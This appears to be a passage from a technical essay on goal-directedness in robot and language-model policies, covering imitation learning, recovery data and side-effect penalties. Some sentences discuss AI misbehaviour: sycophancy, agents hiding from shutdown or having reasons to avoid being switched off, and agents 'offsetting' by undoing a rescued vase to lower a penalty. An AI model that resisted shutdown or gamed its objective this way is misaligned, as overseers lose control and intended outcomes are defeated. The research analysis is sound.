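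### Measuring goals in language models

More recent work applies these ideas to language models, which are easier to test in large numbers than robots. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate how hard a model tries from how capable it is. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

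where $R_\pi$ is the model's performance, $R_{\text{random}}$ is that of random choices, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. For instance, if random choices produce towers of 15 cm, a model's measured skills would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm, then its score is two thirds.

They estimated $R_{\text{full}}$ by testing each skill separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. The team tested eight models in early 2025, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. As a result, most did worse than their skills allowed.

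In another of their tests, the model builds a tower, the tower falls down, and the model can either rebuild it or give up. Except for Google's Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more. Rebuilding is task repair, so it measures how persistently a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues state that they do not measure goals acquired in training. A model that also put the spare blocks back where it had found them would not score higher on these tests.

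Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring unrequested behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key every time. They then removed the door and left the key where it was. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves that were not part of an optimal route went towards the key.

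Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, although an observer who saw only those runs might conclude that it had a goal of collecting keys. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and a robot could have learned to associate open containers with covers in much the same way. They also found traces of the exit's approximate location in the model's internal activity, which behaviour alone could not have revealed.

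Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that such measurements can succeed. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples are not very damaging. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, which seems right, since its behaviour provides no evidence for or against its having that goal.

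Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat now or just to make sure of a later meal. For any goal, one can write another that adds a condition, and the mouse's behaviour may fit both equally well. This makes it hard to say exactly what a policy's goal is. But whether the robot would fetch the paper from the far side of the table is still a matter of fact, however we describe the goal.

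### Which goal could a correction express?

Suppose that a robot does put the paper back because of a goal. There are at least four candidates.

| Candidate goal | What the robot would aim for | What its policy would have to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | The block in the bowl, and the bowl covered if that is part of being finished | What a finished job of this kind looks like |
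| Keeping things as they were | The same sheet back in its original position | The scene before the robot changed it |
| A typical arrangement | A covered bowl, whether or not it was covered before | How such scenes usually look |
| Approval | Whatever a person would rate highly | How that person is likely to react |

The policy may still have been finishing the task even though the block was already in the bowl, because what it learned to treat as a finished job could be broader than the instruction. For example, Physical Intelligence's scoring rules for taking out the rubbish include closing the cupboard. A policy trained on many jobs like this could treat closing things as the last step of any job that begins with opening them.

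When a scene starts out in its usual state, the formal measures cannot distinguish the goal of keeping things as they were from the goal of producing a typical arrangement. For example, if covered bowls are typical and every bowl starts out covered, a robot that leaves the bowl covered in 90% of episodes scores 0.37 nats for both goals. If half of the bowls instead start out uncovered, with a sheet of paper beside them, and the robot leaves 90% of each group covered, it still scores 0.37 nats for the typical arrangement. But it now leaves the bowl as it was in only half of all episodes, so its score for keeping things as they were falls to zero. MEG can therefore help identify a goal if the episodes include situations where the candidate goals require different outcomes.

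Approval is the most demanding candidate, since it requires the policy to represent a person's reaction as well as the state of the table. Some researchers think that language models already have something like this goal. *Goals Without Authors* (2026), by the AI safety organisation LawZero, argues that models pick up goals that nobody specified, first by imitating text written by people with goals, then through reinforcement learning, and that this is a root cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. LawZero has an interest in this diagnosis because it is developing an alternative kind of AI system. Its examples also come from language models rather than robots. A robot that has copied highly rated demonstrations could please people without representing anyone's opinion.

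A goal of approval is difficult to detect from ordinary behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy can affect one thing only through another, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. So if a robot seeks its owner's approval and can affect it only through the state of the table, it will look at least as much like a robot that cares about the table. The two goals lead to different behaviour when the owner cannot see the table, or would be pleased by an arrangement that is neither the original nor the usual one.

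## How imitation alone can produce corrections

A robot can put something back without aiming at any of these outcomes, because behaviour cloning can teach it the movements directly. This can happen in at least four ways. The training data may include demonstrations that start from a mistake. The demonstrators may have tidied up or reset the scene as they worked. A disturbed scene may look so much like a training scene that the policy repeats the actions demonstrated there. Or the policy may apply a skill it learned for another task.

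### What behaviour cloning leaves open

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective of behaviour cloning as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s, \pi)]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of situations the demonstrator encounters, and $\ell(s, \pi)$ measures how badly a policy $\pi$ predicts the demonstrator's action in situation $s$. Training searches the set of available policies, $\Pi$, for the one with the lowest average error.

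The imitation score is an average over only the situations the demonstrator encountered. Once the robot acts for itself, its actions affect what it sees next, so it can reach situations the demonstrator never encountered. If no demonstrator ever dropped a cup, a policy that picks up dropped cups gets the same score as an otherwise identical policy that ignores them. What the robot does with a dropped cup then depends on how the network generalises.

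This makes small errors expensive. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs at most 1, and the policy disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's situations. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy that never gets back on track spends about five steps per run off track on average. If it could recover within three steps, the average would be about 0.3.

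Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can recover in a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if the mistake is irreversible, in which case DAgger does not improve on the $T^2$ growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no imitation method can avoid this growth, even when it can consult the expert.

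Corrections are therefore very valuable to a policy trained by imitation, but behaviour cloning produces them only if the data contains them or the policy generalises to them.

### Demonstrations that begin with a mistake

A policy can learn corrections most directly from recovery data, which are demonstrations that begin in a failed or disturbed state and show how to get out of it. Ordinary datasets contain little recovery data. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a dataset of robot demonstrations.

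Hu and colleagues deliberately collected recovery data. People watched a trained policy control a robot and took over when it seemed about to fail. They first moved the robot back to a situation like those earlier in the demonstrations, then completed the step. The team trained the policy on both the recovery and the completion, using the usual imitation objective.

People sometimes undid a robot's progress when they moved it back, and the robots learned to do the same by copying them. Undoing progress can be worthwhile because returning to a familiar position is often easier than finishing a delicate step from an awkward one, and every return gives the robot another try. If each attempt to get a shirt onto a hanger worked half the time, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. On three real tasks and one simulated one, the method beat the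 previous best with a tenth of the data collection time.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) also removes the history of the mistake. Its first training stage cuts the corrective part out of a recording and stores it as a separate episode, so the policy learns to respond to the failed state rather than to the events that led to it. After this stage alone, we would expect a policy to pick up a cup that a person knocked over as readily as one it knocked over itself.

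Developers have deliberately trained some recent systems to set fallen objects upright. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to do the task and another to carry out recoveries, such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model monitors the robot and controls when the recovery policy runs. After a recovery, it compares the scene with images from the start of the run to check that the task can resume, though objects need not be exactly where they were. On four real-robot tasks, the recovery skills raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5%.

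In this robot, the monitor compares the current scene with the original one, and the network that moves the arm receives an instruction to stand an object up. The network can follow that instruction without any record of the original scene, though an onlooker might conclude that the robot remembers how things were and puts them back.

Very little data can also be enough to produce a correction that looks thoughtful. In *AdaRSI* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a robot sometimes knocked over a cola bottle that it was supposed to put in a basket. A coding agent identified the problem, controlled the arm to collect 20 demonstrations of grasping a fallen bottle, and trained a specialist policy on them. The robot then completed eight of ten trials with the objects in their standard arrangement, up from six. The recovery still failed if the bottle rolled off the table before the robot could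 grasp it.

### Demonstrators who put things back

The examples above are all task repair. A policy can also learn restoration from ordinary demonstrations, because people put things back as part of their normal work.

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which policies do household chores in a simulator, people controlling the robot demonstrated switching on a radio. They picked the radio up and later put it back. A robot that has just lifted the radio sees almost the same image as one that is about to put it down. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), who won the first competition, report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that this task was hard because their model confused the two moments when it had no separate estimate of how far the task had progressed.

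A policy with this problem could put the radio back in its original place before switching it on. This would look like restoration, but the policy would only be continuing from the wrong point in a demonstration.

Recordings can also include what people did after finishing the task. In the 2025 data, many demonstrations continued after the task had succeeded, and the winning team trained on those extra frames. A year later, some of the same people reviewed their failures and concluded that these frames had often taught the policy to stop before the task was complete. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that they removed the frames from their next training run. In a sample of ten tasks, failures involving the wrong order of actions fell from 13 episodes to about 7, although better labels for the stages of each task may also have helped.

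The people in these recordings were mostly idle after succeeding, so the policy learned to be idle too. If they had cleared up instead, it would presumably have learned to do that.

GEN-1.5 has had much more opportunity to learn this. Generalist trained it on randomly chosen continuous stretches of activity in homes, warehouses and factories, which probably include what people do between tasks. The company also suggests that the model may be able to learn from a single demonstration because it has learned to detect and continue the repetitive cycles in physical work. That could also help to explain the returned sheet of paper. Someone who packs boxes all day has to return the bench to its starting arrangement before packing the next one. A model that continues such cycles would put back things that its current task no longer requires.

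### Repeating a stored sequence

A policy trained by imitation sometimes makes a correction that appears in none of its demonstrations. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) give a well-known example in *Diffusion Policy*. Their method refines a random sequence of movements, step by step, into one that suits the camera images. They trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move to an end zone. In one test, they shifted the block after the arm had finished pushing and was heading for the end zone. The arm turned back, pushed the block onto the target again, and then went to the end zone.

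Chi and colleagues say that this behaviour "was never demonstrated" and suggest that the policy may be able to produce new behaviour in response to unfamiliar observations. They say the same of a robot that picked up a mug again after dropping it.

The sequence as a whole was new, but its parts may have appeared in the demonstrations. The policy received only its most recent observations, so it may have had no record that the block had ever been on the target. Early in the demonstrations, the block was also off its target with the arm nearby. The policy could have turned back simply because the scene looked like one in which people push the block.

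The same method did worse when a mistake led to a less familiar situation. In a task of unrolling a dog mat, robots that missed their first grasp often got stuck repeating the same movement. When folding shirts, some kept adjusting the shirt at the end instead of stopping.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested how closely this kind of policy copies its training data. They gave it 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions on a table. Then they put the cup between those positions, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, added unfamiliar objects, and even replaced that camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. For each test they calculated

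$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)}, \tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)}, \tau^{(2)})}$$

where $\tau^{(r)}$ is the robot's path, $\tau^{(1)}$ and $\tau^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest training paths, and $s$ is the average distance between two paths. A score of 1 means that the robot exactly repeated a training path, and a score of 0.5 means that it went halfway between two of them.

In every kind of test, the robot almost exactly repeated one of its training paths. A policy that had learned a general rule for reaching cups should have taken an intermediate path to a cup in an intermediate position. When the images were very unfamiliar, including the cat and the dog, the robot tended to fall back on the same one or two paths.

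He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. A small network converts the camera images and the gripper's position into a short list of numbers. The system finds the training moment with the most similar list, and the robot carries out the actions recorded there. With the cup in its training positions, the table and Diffusion Policy both succeeded every time, but the table took about 0.009 seconds to choose actions, while Diffusion Policy took 2.65.

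This table uses the entry nearest to the input, so it doesn't need an entry for every possible input, unlike the complete lookup table in the previous section. It contains no representation of a grasped cup, but it can still correct for some disturbances. If someone moves the cup, the robot observes the scene again after its current sequence of actions. A different entry now matches best, so the robot reaches towards the new position. A similar table of block-pushing demonstrations could make an arm turn back to a block that someone had moved.

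We shouldn't assume that larger policies work this way. He et al. tested one skill with very little data, and they say it is uncertain whether their results would hold with more data. They illustrate the effect of more data with a network that learns to generate points on the outline of a star. After training on 20 points, a large network mostly reproduced those points, but after training on 100,000, it filled in the whole outline. In 2025, they thought robot policies had not yet reached this second stage.

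Other policies copy less literally. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Sznaier Camps et al., 2026), a later version of the study, reports that a policy called ACT generalised its actions but was brittle in unfamiliar situations. GR00T, a larger model from Nvidia, mixed interpolation with memorisation.

Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on demonstrations of a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan. The robot used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched almost 1.9 million pretraining scenes for similar activities, and even the closest ones bore little resemblance to this. The search relied on language, so it could have missed a relevant movement that nobody had described. Still, the robot is unlikely to have been repeating one stored sequence from start to finish.

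### Borrowing skills from other tasks

The BEHAVIOR results are useful here because the 200 demonstrations of each task contained very few mistakes. If the person controlling the robot failed at a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step and the person tried again, so the demonstration did not include the failed attempt.

Larchenko and colleagues of the Robot Learning Collective found in 2025 that models trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes. When they trained the same architecture on all 50 tasks, it recovered in many ways, such as by picking up fallen objects. They attribute this to skills learned from other tasks. A robot that has learned to pick things up for one chore can do the same when it drops something during another, even if nobody dropped anything in the demonstrations of the second chore.

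However, the robot often closed its gripper on empty air and then got stuck, because it had to open the gripper before it could try again. In the demonstrations for all 50 tasks, people almost never opened the gripper straight after closing it, since they had nearly always caught the object. The policy therefore had few examples of reopening to learn from. It sometimes learned to do so, but too rarely to improve its success rate much.

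The team solved this with a hand-written rule. If the gripper was fully closed at a stage of the task where it never closed fully in the demonstrations, the software opened it. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. According to the Robot Learning Collective, the resulting behaviour was "surprisingly similar" to what policies learn from proper recovery data. Someone watching a video would probably credit the policy with noticing its mistake, even though the rule had opened the gripper.

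The contrast between dropped objects and missed grasps is some of the best evidence for borrowed skills. If the policy had represented the outcome "object in hand" and used it to choose actions, we might expect it to reopen an empty gripper about as readily as it picked up a fallen object. Instead, its corrections depended on whether the necessary movement was common somewhere in the data. The policy behaved much as we would expect if it had no goal representation, although it could have represented the outcome without having learned how to reach it from an unfamiliar position.

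Real robots also vary greatly in how often they recover. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four models recovered from a failure without help when they had the opportunity. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 recovered 31% of the time and Wall-X 21%, compared with 6% for ACT and 3% for SmolVLA. When packing several objects, ACT and SmolVLA had 33 opportunities between them and never recovered. The models differ in size and design as well as in training, so we can't attribute the gap to broader training alone. But the results do show that imitation often fails to produce corrections even when the task requires them.

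### Is this goal-directed behaviour?

The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed 12.4% of its private test runs. The 2026 challenge doubled the number of tasks to 100. Its runner-up, which He, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, completed 41.2%, although on a different set of tasks.

The most detailed account of recovery concerns the Robot Learning Collective's new policy, which came ninth. Larchenko and colleagues report that it tried to recover more often than its predecessor and with less hesitation. In one run, it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. In another, it put a rubbish bin down too early, then placed a can straight into the bin, skipping the usual step of picking the bin up again. It sometimes used its other arm after a mistake. The team finds it promising that "such goal-directed behavior" can be learned from demonstrations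 alone.

In the previous section's terms, these examples are evidence of adaptation. The rubbish bin example is the strongest, because the policy skipped a step that had become unnecessary and still reached the right result. But imitation could explain even this example more simply. A robot holding a can next to a bin may be in much the same situation as one late in a demonstration, when the next action is to drop the can in.

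The same report contains several reasons to doubt that the policy adapts very widely.

- In a task that involved cooking bacon, the score fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. In seven of the ten test runs, the bacon tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm below its height in every training demonstration. The policy also scored zero in the other three runs, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation.
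- If the policy skipped an early step, it might be unable to continue. For example, it could reach the fridge with both hands full and have no way to open the door.
- When packing books, it sometimes tried to pick up the books before it had positioned the box, even though its own estimate of the current stage was correct.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes a similar case from a student's team in the 2025 competition. The policy that retried failed grasps after training on 22 tasks would also carry a box to the garage and leave without putting it down. Sometimes it tried to open a door again when it was already halfway through the open doorway, and it collided with the frame. Trying to reopen the door was a correction of a problem that did not exist, and a policy that reacts to how a scene looks at each moment could easily make this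 mistake.

The 2026 policy's recoveries also did not come entirely from demonstrations. A version of the rule for opening the gripper was still running, and at least some of the retries depended on it. The training data may have contained some recoveries too. Larchenko and colleagues say at one point that the policy trained without recovery examples, but elsewhere they say that the demonstrations contain "almost no recoveries", and their method for dividing demonstrations into stages has to handle "retries and extra steps". Even a small share of the 20,000 demonstrations could be hundreds of examples. Larchenko and colleagues don't report how often the policy tried to recover or how often it succeeded.

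Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than of a goal. A person who wants the bacon cooked but can't reach the shelf also fails. The robot's body was probably not the obstacle in most cases. The team turned the policy's failures into short recovery exercises and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the same simulated robot through software tools. Astra solved every exercise the team tried. The learned policy lacked either the movements or whatever would have triggered them, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

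Adding recovery data to the 2026 policy's training helped less than one might expect. Scripted recoveries raised a radio specialist's success rate from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. Human corrections raised the score on a coffee-making task from 0.267 to 0.367, a difference that could have been chance. As the main training run continued, the policy closed most of the gap without the added data. This improvement is the best reason to think that broad imitation does more than store individual corrections.

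### Can imitation teach goals?

Generalist reports that GEN-1.5's improvisation gets stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because a lightly adapted model stays closer to what it learned in pretraining and can draw on a wider range of behaviour. This fits the BEHAVIOR finding that models trained on one task never recovered. But it doesn't show whether pretraining taught the model a large stock of skills or something more like a goal.

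Defenders of the goal explanation can reply that imitation and goals are closely connected because, as the first section noted, representing what people are trying to achieve can help a network predict their actions. Whether it helps depends on the data. Suppose that people put a block into a red bowl in half of the recordings and into a blue bowl in the other half, and that something earlier in each recording reveals which bowl the person has in mind. A policy that ignores this clue can at best assign each bowl a probability of one half, so its error at the moment of choice is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ nats. A policy that infers what the person wants can reduce the error almost to zero. But if everyone always uses the red bowl, a fixed routine predicts just as well as a policy that infers what the person wants.

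On this view, representing goals helps a network little when it trains on a single task and much more when it trains on many. That would also explain why recovery appeared only after training on many tasks. But we would expect the same result if the network were reusing skills it learned from other tasks.

The network might also infer from the clue a routine to carry out rather than an outcome to bring about. The 2026 BEHAVIOR policy received a learned list of numbers that identified which of the 100 chores to do, with no written instructions. This list may have worked more like the name of a routine than a description of a finished kitchen, since the policy could get lost when the steps came in an unusual order.

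GEN-1.5 provides somewhat better evidence for goals. Generalist can put a single recorded demonstration into the model's 30-second window, and the robot then attempts the same task with no change to the model's parameters. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The company says the model "must infer the goal from the demonstration". In some tests, the demonstration came from a simulator, and the real robot could still do the task with objects of different sizes and positions, where copying the recorded movements would not have worked.

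So the model must extract some information about what the demonstration was for. This information might represent an outcome, such as the money being outside the wallet, or only select a type of movement, such as pulling a flat object out of a pouch. A success rate doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because both would often produce the same behaviour.

If a policy can learn goals by imitation, then finding the source of a correction in its training data does not count against explaining the correction by a goal. Someone who puts the lid back on a jar usually wants the jar closed, and a policy trained on recordings of such people could learn the movement, the goal or both. Any goal it learned this way would be the one those people had, so it might try to close every jar, including one that its owner had left open on purpose.

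## How a reward or a side-effect penalty can produce corrections

A robot can also learn to put things back without a demonstration, because doing so increased its reward during training. If it closes a jar by chance and its reward goes up, reinforcement learning makes closing jars more likely. In several published experiments we know exactly what the designers rewarded, so we can work out why the system undid something and compare that reason with what an onlooker would probably have guessed.

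### Charging for side effects

Rewards usually describe the task and nothing else. If a robot earns a point for carrying a box across a room as fast as possible, it gains by walking through a vase that stands in its way. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the house. An impact penalty avoids this by charging for change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for each step as

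$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The state after that action is $s_{t+1}$, the baseline is $s'_{t+1}$, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. The weight $\beta$ has to be large enough that the robot walks around the vase, but small enough that a cooking robot will still break eggs for an omelette.

Researchers have mainly considered three baselines:

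- The **starting-state baseline** is the world as it was when the robot began, $s'_t = s_0$.
- The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$.

If nothing moves except the robot, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. To separate them, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, two of their three measures of deviation led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have changed the world from its starting state. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, because the customer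 would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing. A household robot with a starting-state baseline might similarly return a book to the shelf every time its owner took it down.

### Measuring how much has changed

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But then every irreversible change gets the maximum charge, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead. They first define how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

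$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is then the average loss of reachability, compared with the baseline, over all $m$ possible states $z_1, \dots, z_m$:

$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left\{0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\right\}$$

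Suppose a robot has moved a chair from the table to the middle of the room and would need five extra steps to put it back. If $\gamma_r = 0.99$, every state with the chair at the table is about 5% less reachable than before, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$. The robot incurs a small penalty at every step until it returns the chair. If $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty depends only on whether the robot could ever reach those states, so the robot incurs none for a chair it could still put back. The undiscounted version discourages breaking things but gives the robot little reason to restore anything.

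Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on what an agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ in addition to the task reward $R$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$$\text{Total reward} = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{Q_{R_1}(s,\varnothing) + \dots + Q_{R_n}(s,\varnothing)}$$

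$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most that an agent could expect to earn from reward function $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the total that the agent could earn after doing nothing keeps the penalty at a reasonable scale. The formula uses the stepwise baseline because it compares acting with doing nothing at every step.

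Unlike relative reachability, this penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains to discourage an agent from hiding from people who want to switch it off. Hiding lets the agent keep abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. In small gridworlds, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent damage.

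Researchers still use objectives of this form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts $\lambda$ as the system runs to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the outcome of a decision, such as whether to operate on a patient, and subtracts a weighted harm rate measured against a reference action.

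### The vase on the conveyor belt

Another of the 2018 gridworlds contains a vase on a conveyor belt. If the vase reaches the end, it falls off and breaks. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and we want the agent to do that and then stop.

Suppose that saving the vase earns 1 point, and that each step on which the vase's fate differs from the baseline costs 0.2. The agent then has three main options:

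| What the agent does | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the vase and keeps it for ten steps | $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1.0$ | $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ |
| Saves the vase and puts it back after two steps | $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ | $1 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.6$ |
| Does nothing | $0$ | $0$ |

If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so under the inaction baseline a safe vase is a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it on every step. Putting the vase back on the belt stops the penalty, and the agent keeps the point it has already earned. Its best strategy is therefore to rescue the vase and then return it to be broken. This is offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own actions, including wanted effects, to lower an impact penalty.

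Changing the size of the penalty does not help, because no positive penalty makes saving the vase and keeping it the agent's best option. If the penalty is $c$ per step instead of 0.2, keeping the vase scores $1 - 10c$ and returning it scores $1 - 2c$. Returning it is better than keeping it for any positive $c$, and once $c$ exceeds 0.5, the agent does best to leave the vase where it is.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so keeping it off the belt adds no penalty. Putting it back would change the vase's outcome again and add another penalty of 0.2. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because it does not penalize a single action repeatedly.

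Agents in the experiments behaved as this arithmetic suggests. Without a penalty, they nearly always took the vase off the belt and left it off. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, they took it off and then put it back. Undiscounted relative reachability did not have this effect. The agent could always return the vase to the belt, so taking it off incurred no penalty that putting it back could remove.

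Someone who saw only the end of such a run would see the agent carefully return the vase to exactly where it had been. They might conclude that the agent respected its owner's arrangement, when it was in fact destroying the vase it had been asked to save.

The experiments also show that very different mechanisms can produce this behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, so their trained agent was a lookup table. It stored an estimate of future reward for every action in every state, and the agent picked the action with the highest estimate. The training software calculated the baseline, so the finished table only needed to contain the resulting numbers. Turner and colleagues found the same offsetting in agents that planned. These agents used a perfect model of the gridworld to simulate up to nine steps ahead, then compared the result with what would have happened if they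 had done nothing. Both kinds of agent put the vase back, but only the planners used a representation of an outcome to choose their actions.

### The door that the robot should close

In other cases, we want an agent to undo what it did. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

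A simple stepwise baseline misses delayed damage like this. By the time the vase breaks, it would break whether or not the agent did anything on that step, so the agent receives no penalty. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what would happen if the agent acted now and then stopped, and compares this with what would happen if it stopped immediately. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door.

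But the agent is penalized whether or not it closes the door afterwards. With the same numbers as before and a point for reaching the shop, leaving the door open scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. If the measure counts every change, closing the door subtracts another 0.2 because it changes the vase's fate again, and the score falls to 0.6. If the measure counts only losses, the score stays at 0.8. The agent gains nothing by closing the door in either case.

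The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. If the agent had stayed at home, the vase would be intact, so the agent loses 0.2 on every step that the vase is broken. Over ten steps, leaving the door open scores $-1.0$, while closing it after one step scores 0.8.

The stepwise baseline gives the right result for the conveyor belt and the wrong one for the door, while the inaction baseline does the opposite. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, but getting the vase off the belt was the task itself.

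They suggest using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that matter. In the conveyor-belt example, the designer could give 1 point for every step the vase is safe, rather than a single point for saving it. Keeping the vase safe for ten steps then scores $10 - 2 = 8$, while putting it back on the belt after two scores $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this.

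- The continuing reward has to be larger than the penalty, or the agent won't keep the vase. But a reward that large may also lead the agent to ignore real damage that comes with finishing the task.
- Many tasks have no finished state to reward. They bring in reward bit by bit as the agent works.
- An agent that keeps earning points for finished work has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the example, switching it off after two steps would cost it 6.4 points.

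Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent would leave alone anything caused by reaching the goal, such as the vase staying in one piece, but could undo everything else. They say it is unclear how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal, and they call offsetting an unsolved problem.

The causal rule also seems too strict in some cases. If a robot's task is to put a cup of coffee on a table and the cup leaves a wet ring, reaching the goal caused the ring, so the rule would stop the robot from wiping it up. Krakovna and colleagues' criterion handles this better because the ring was never part of the task, but it requires somebody to say what the task includes.

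This matters for the robot that put a sheet of paper back on a bowl. If the task was only to get a block into the bowl, the robot removed the paper just to do that, and returning it is like closing the door. If the owner also wanted the bowl open, the same movements are more like putting the vase back on the belt.

### Why putting things back is often right

It may seem odd to penalise change at all, since many changes to a room would be improvements. One justification is that somebody may want to use the room later. The 2020 paper turns this into a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some state. In a world without chance events, the agent's credit for future task $i$ is

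$$\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, and $n'_i$ is the number it would take if the agent had done nothing so far.

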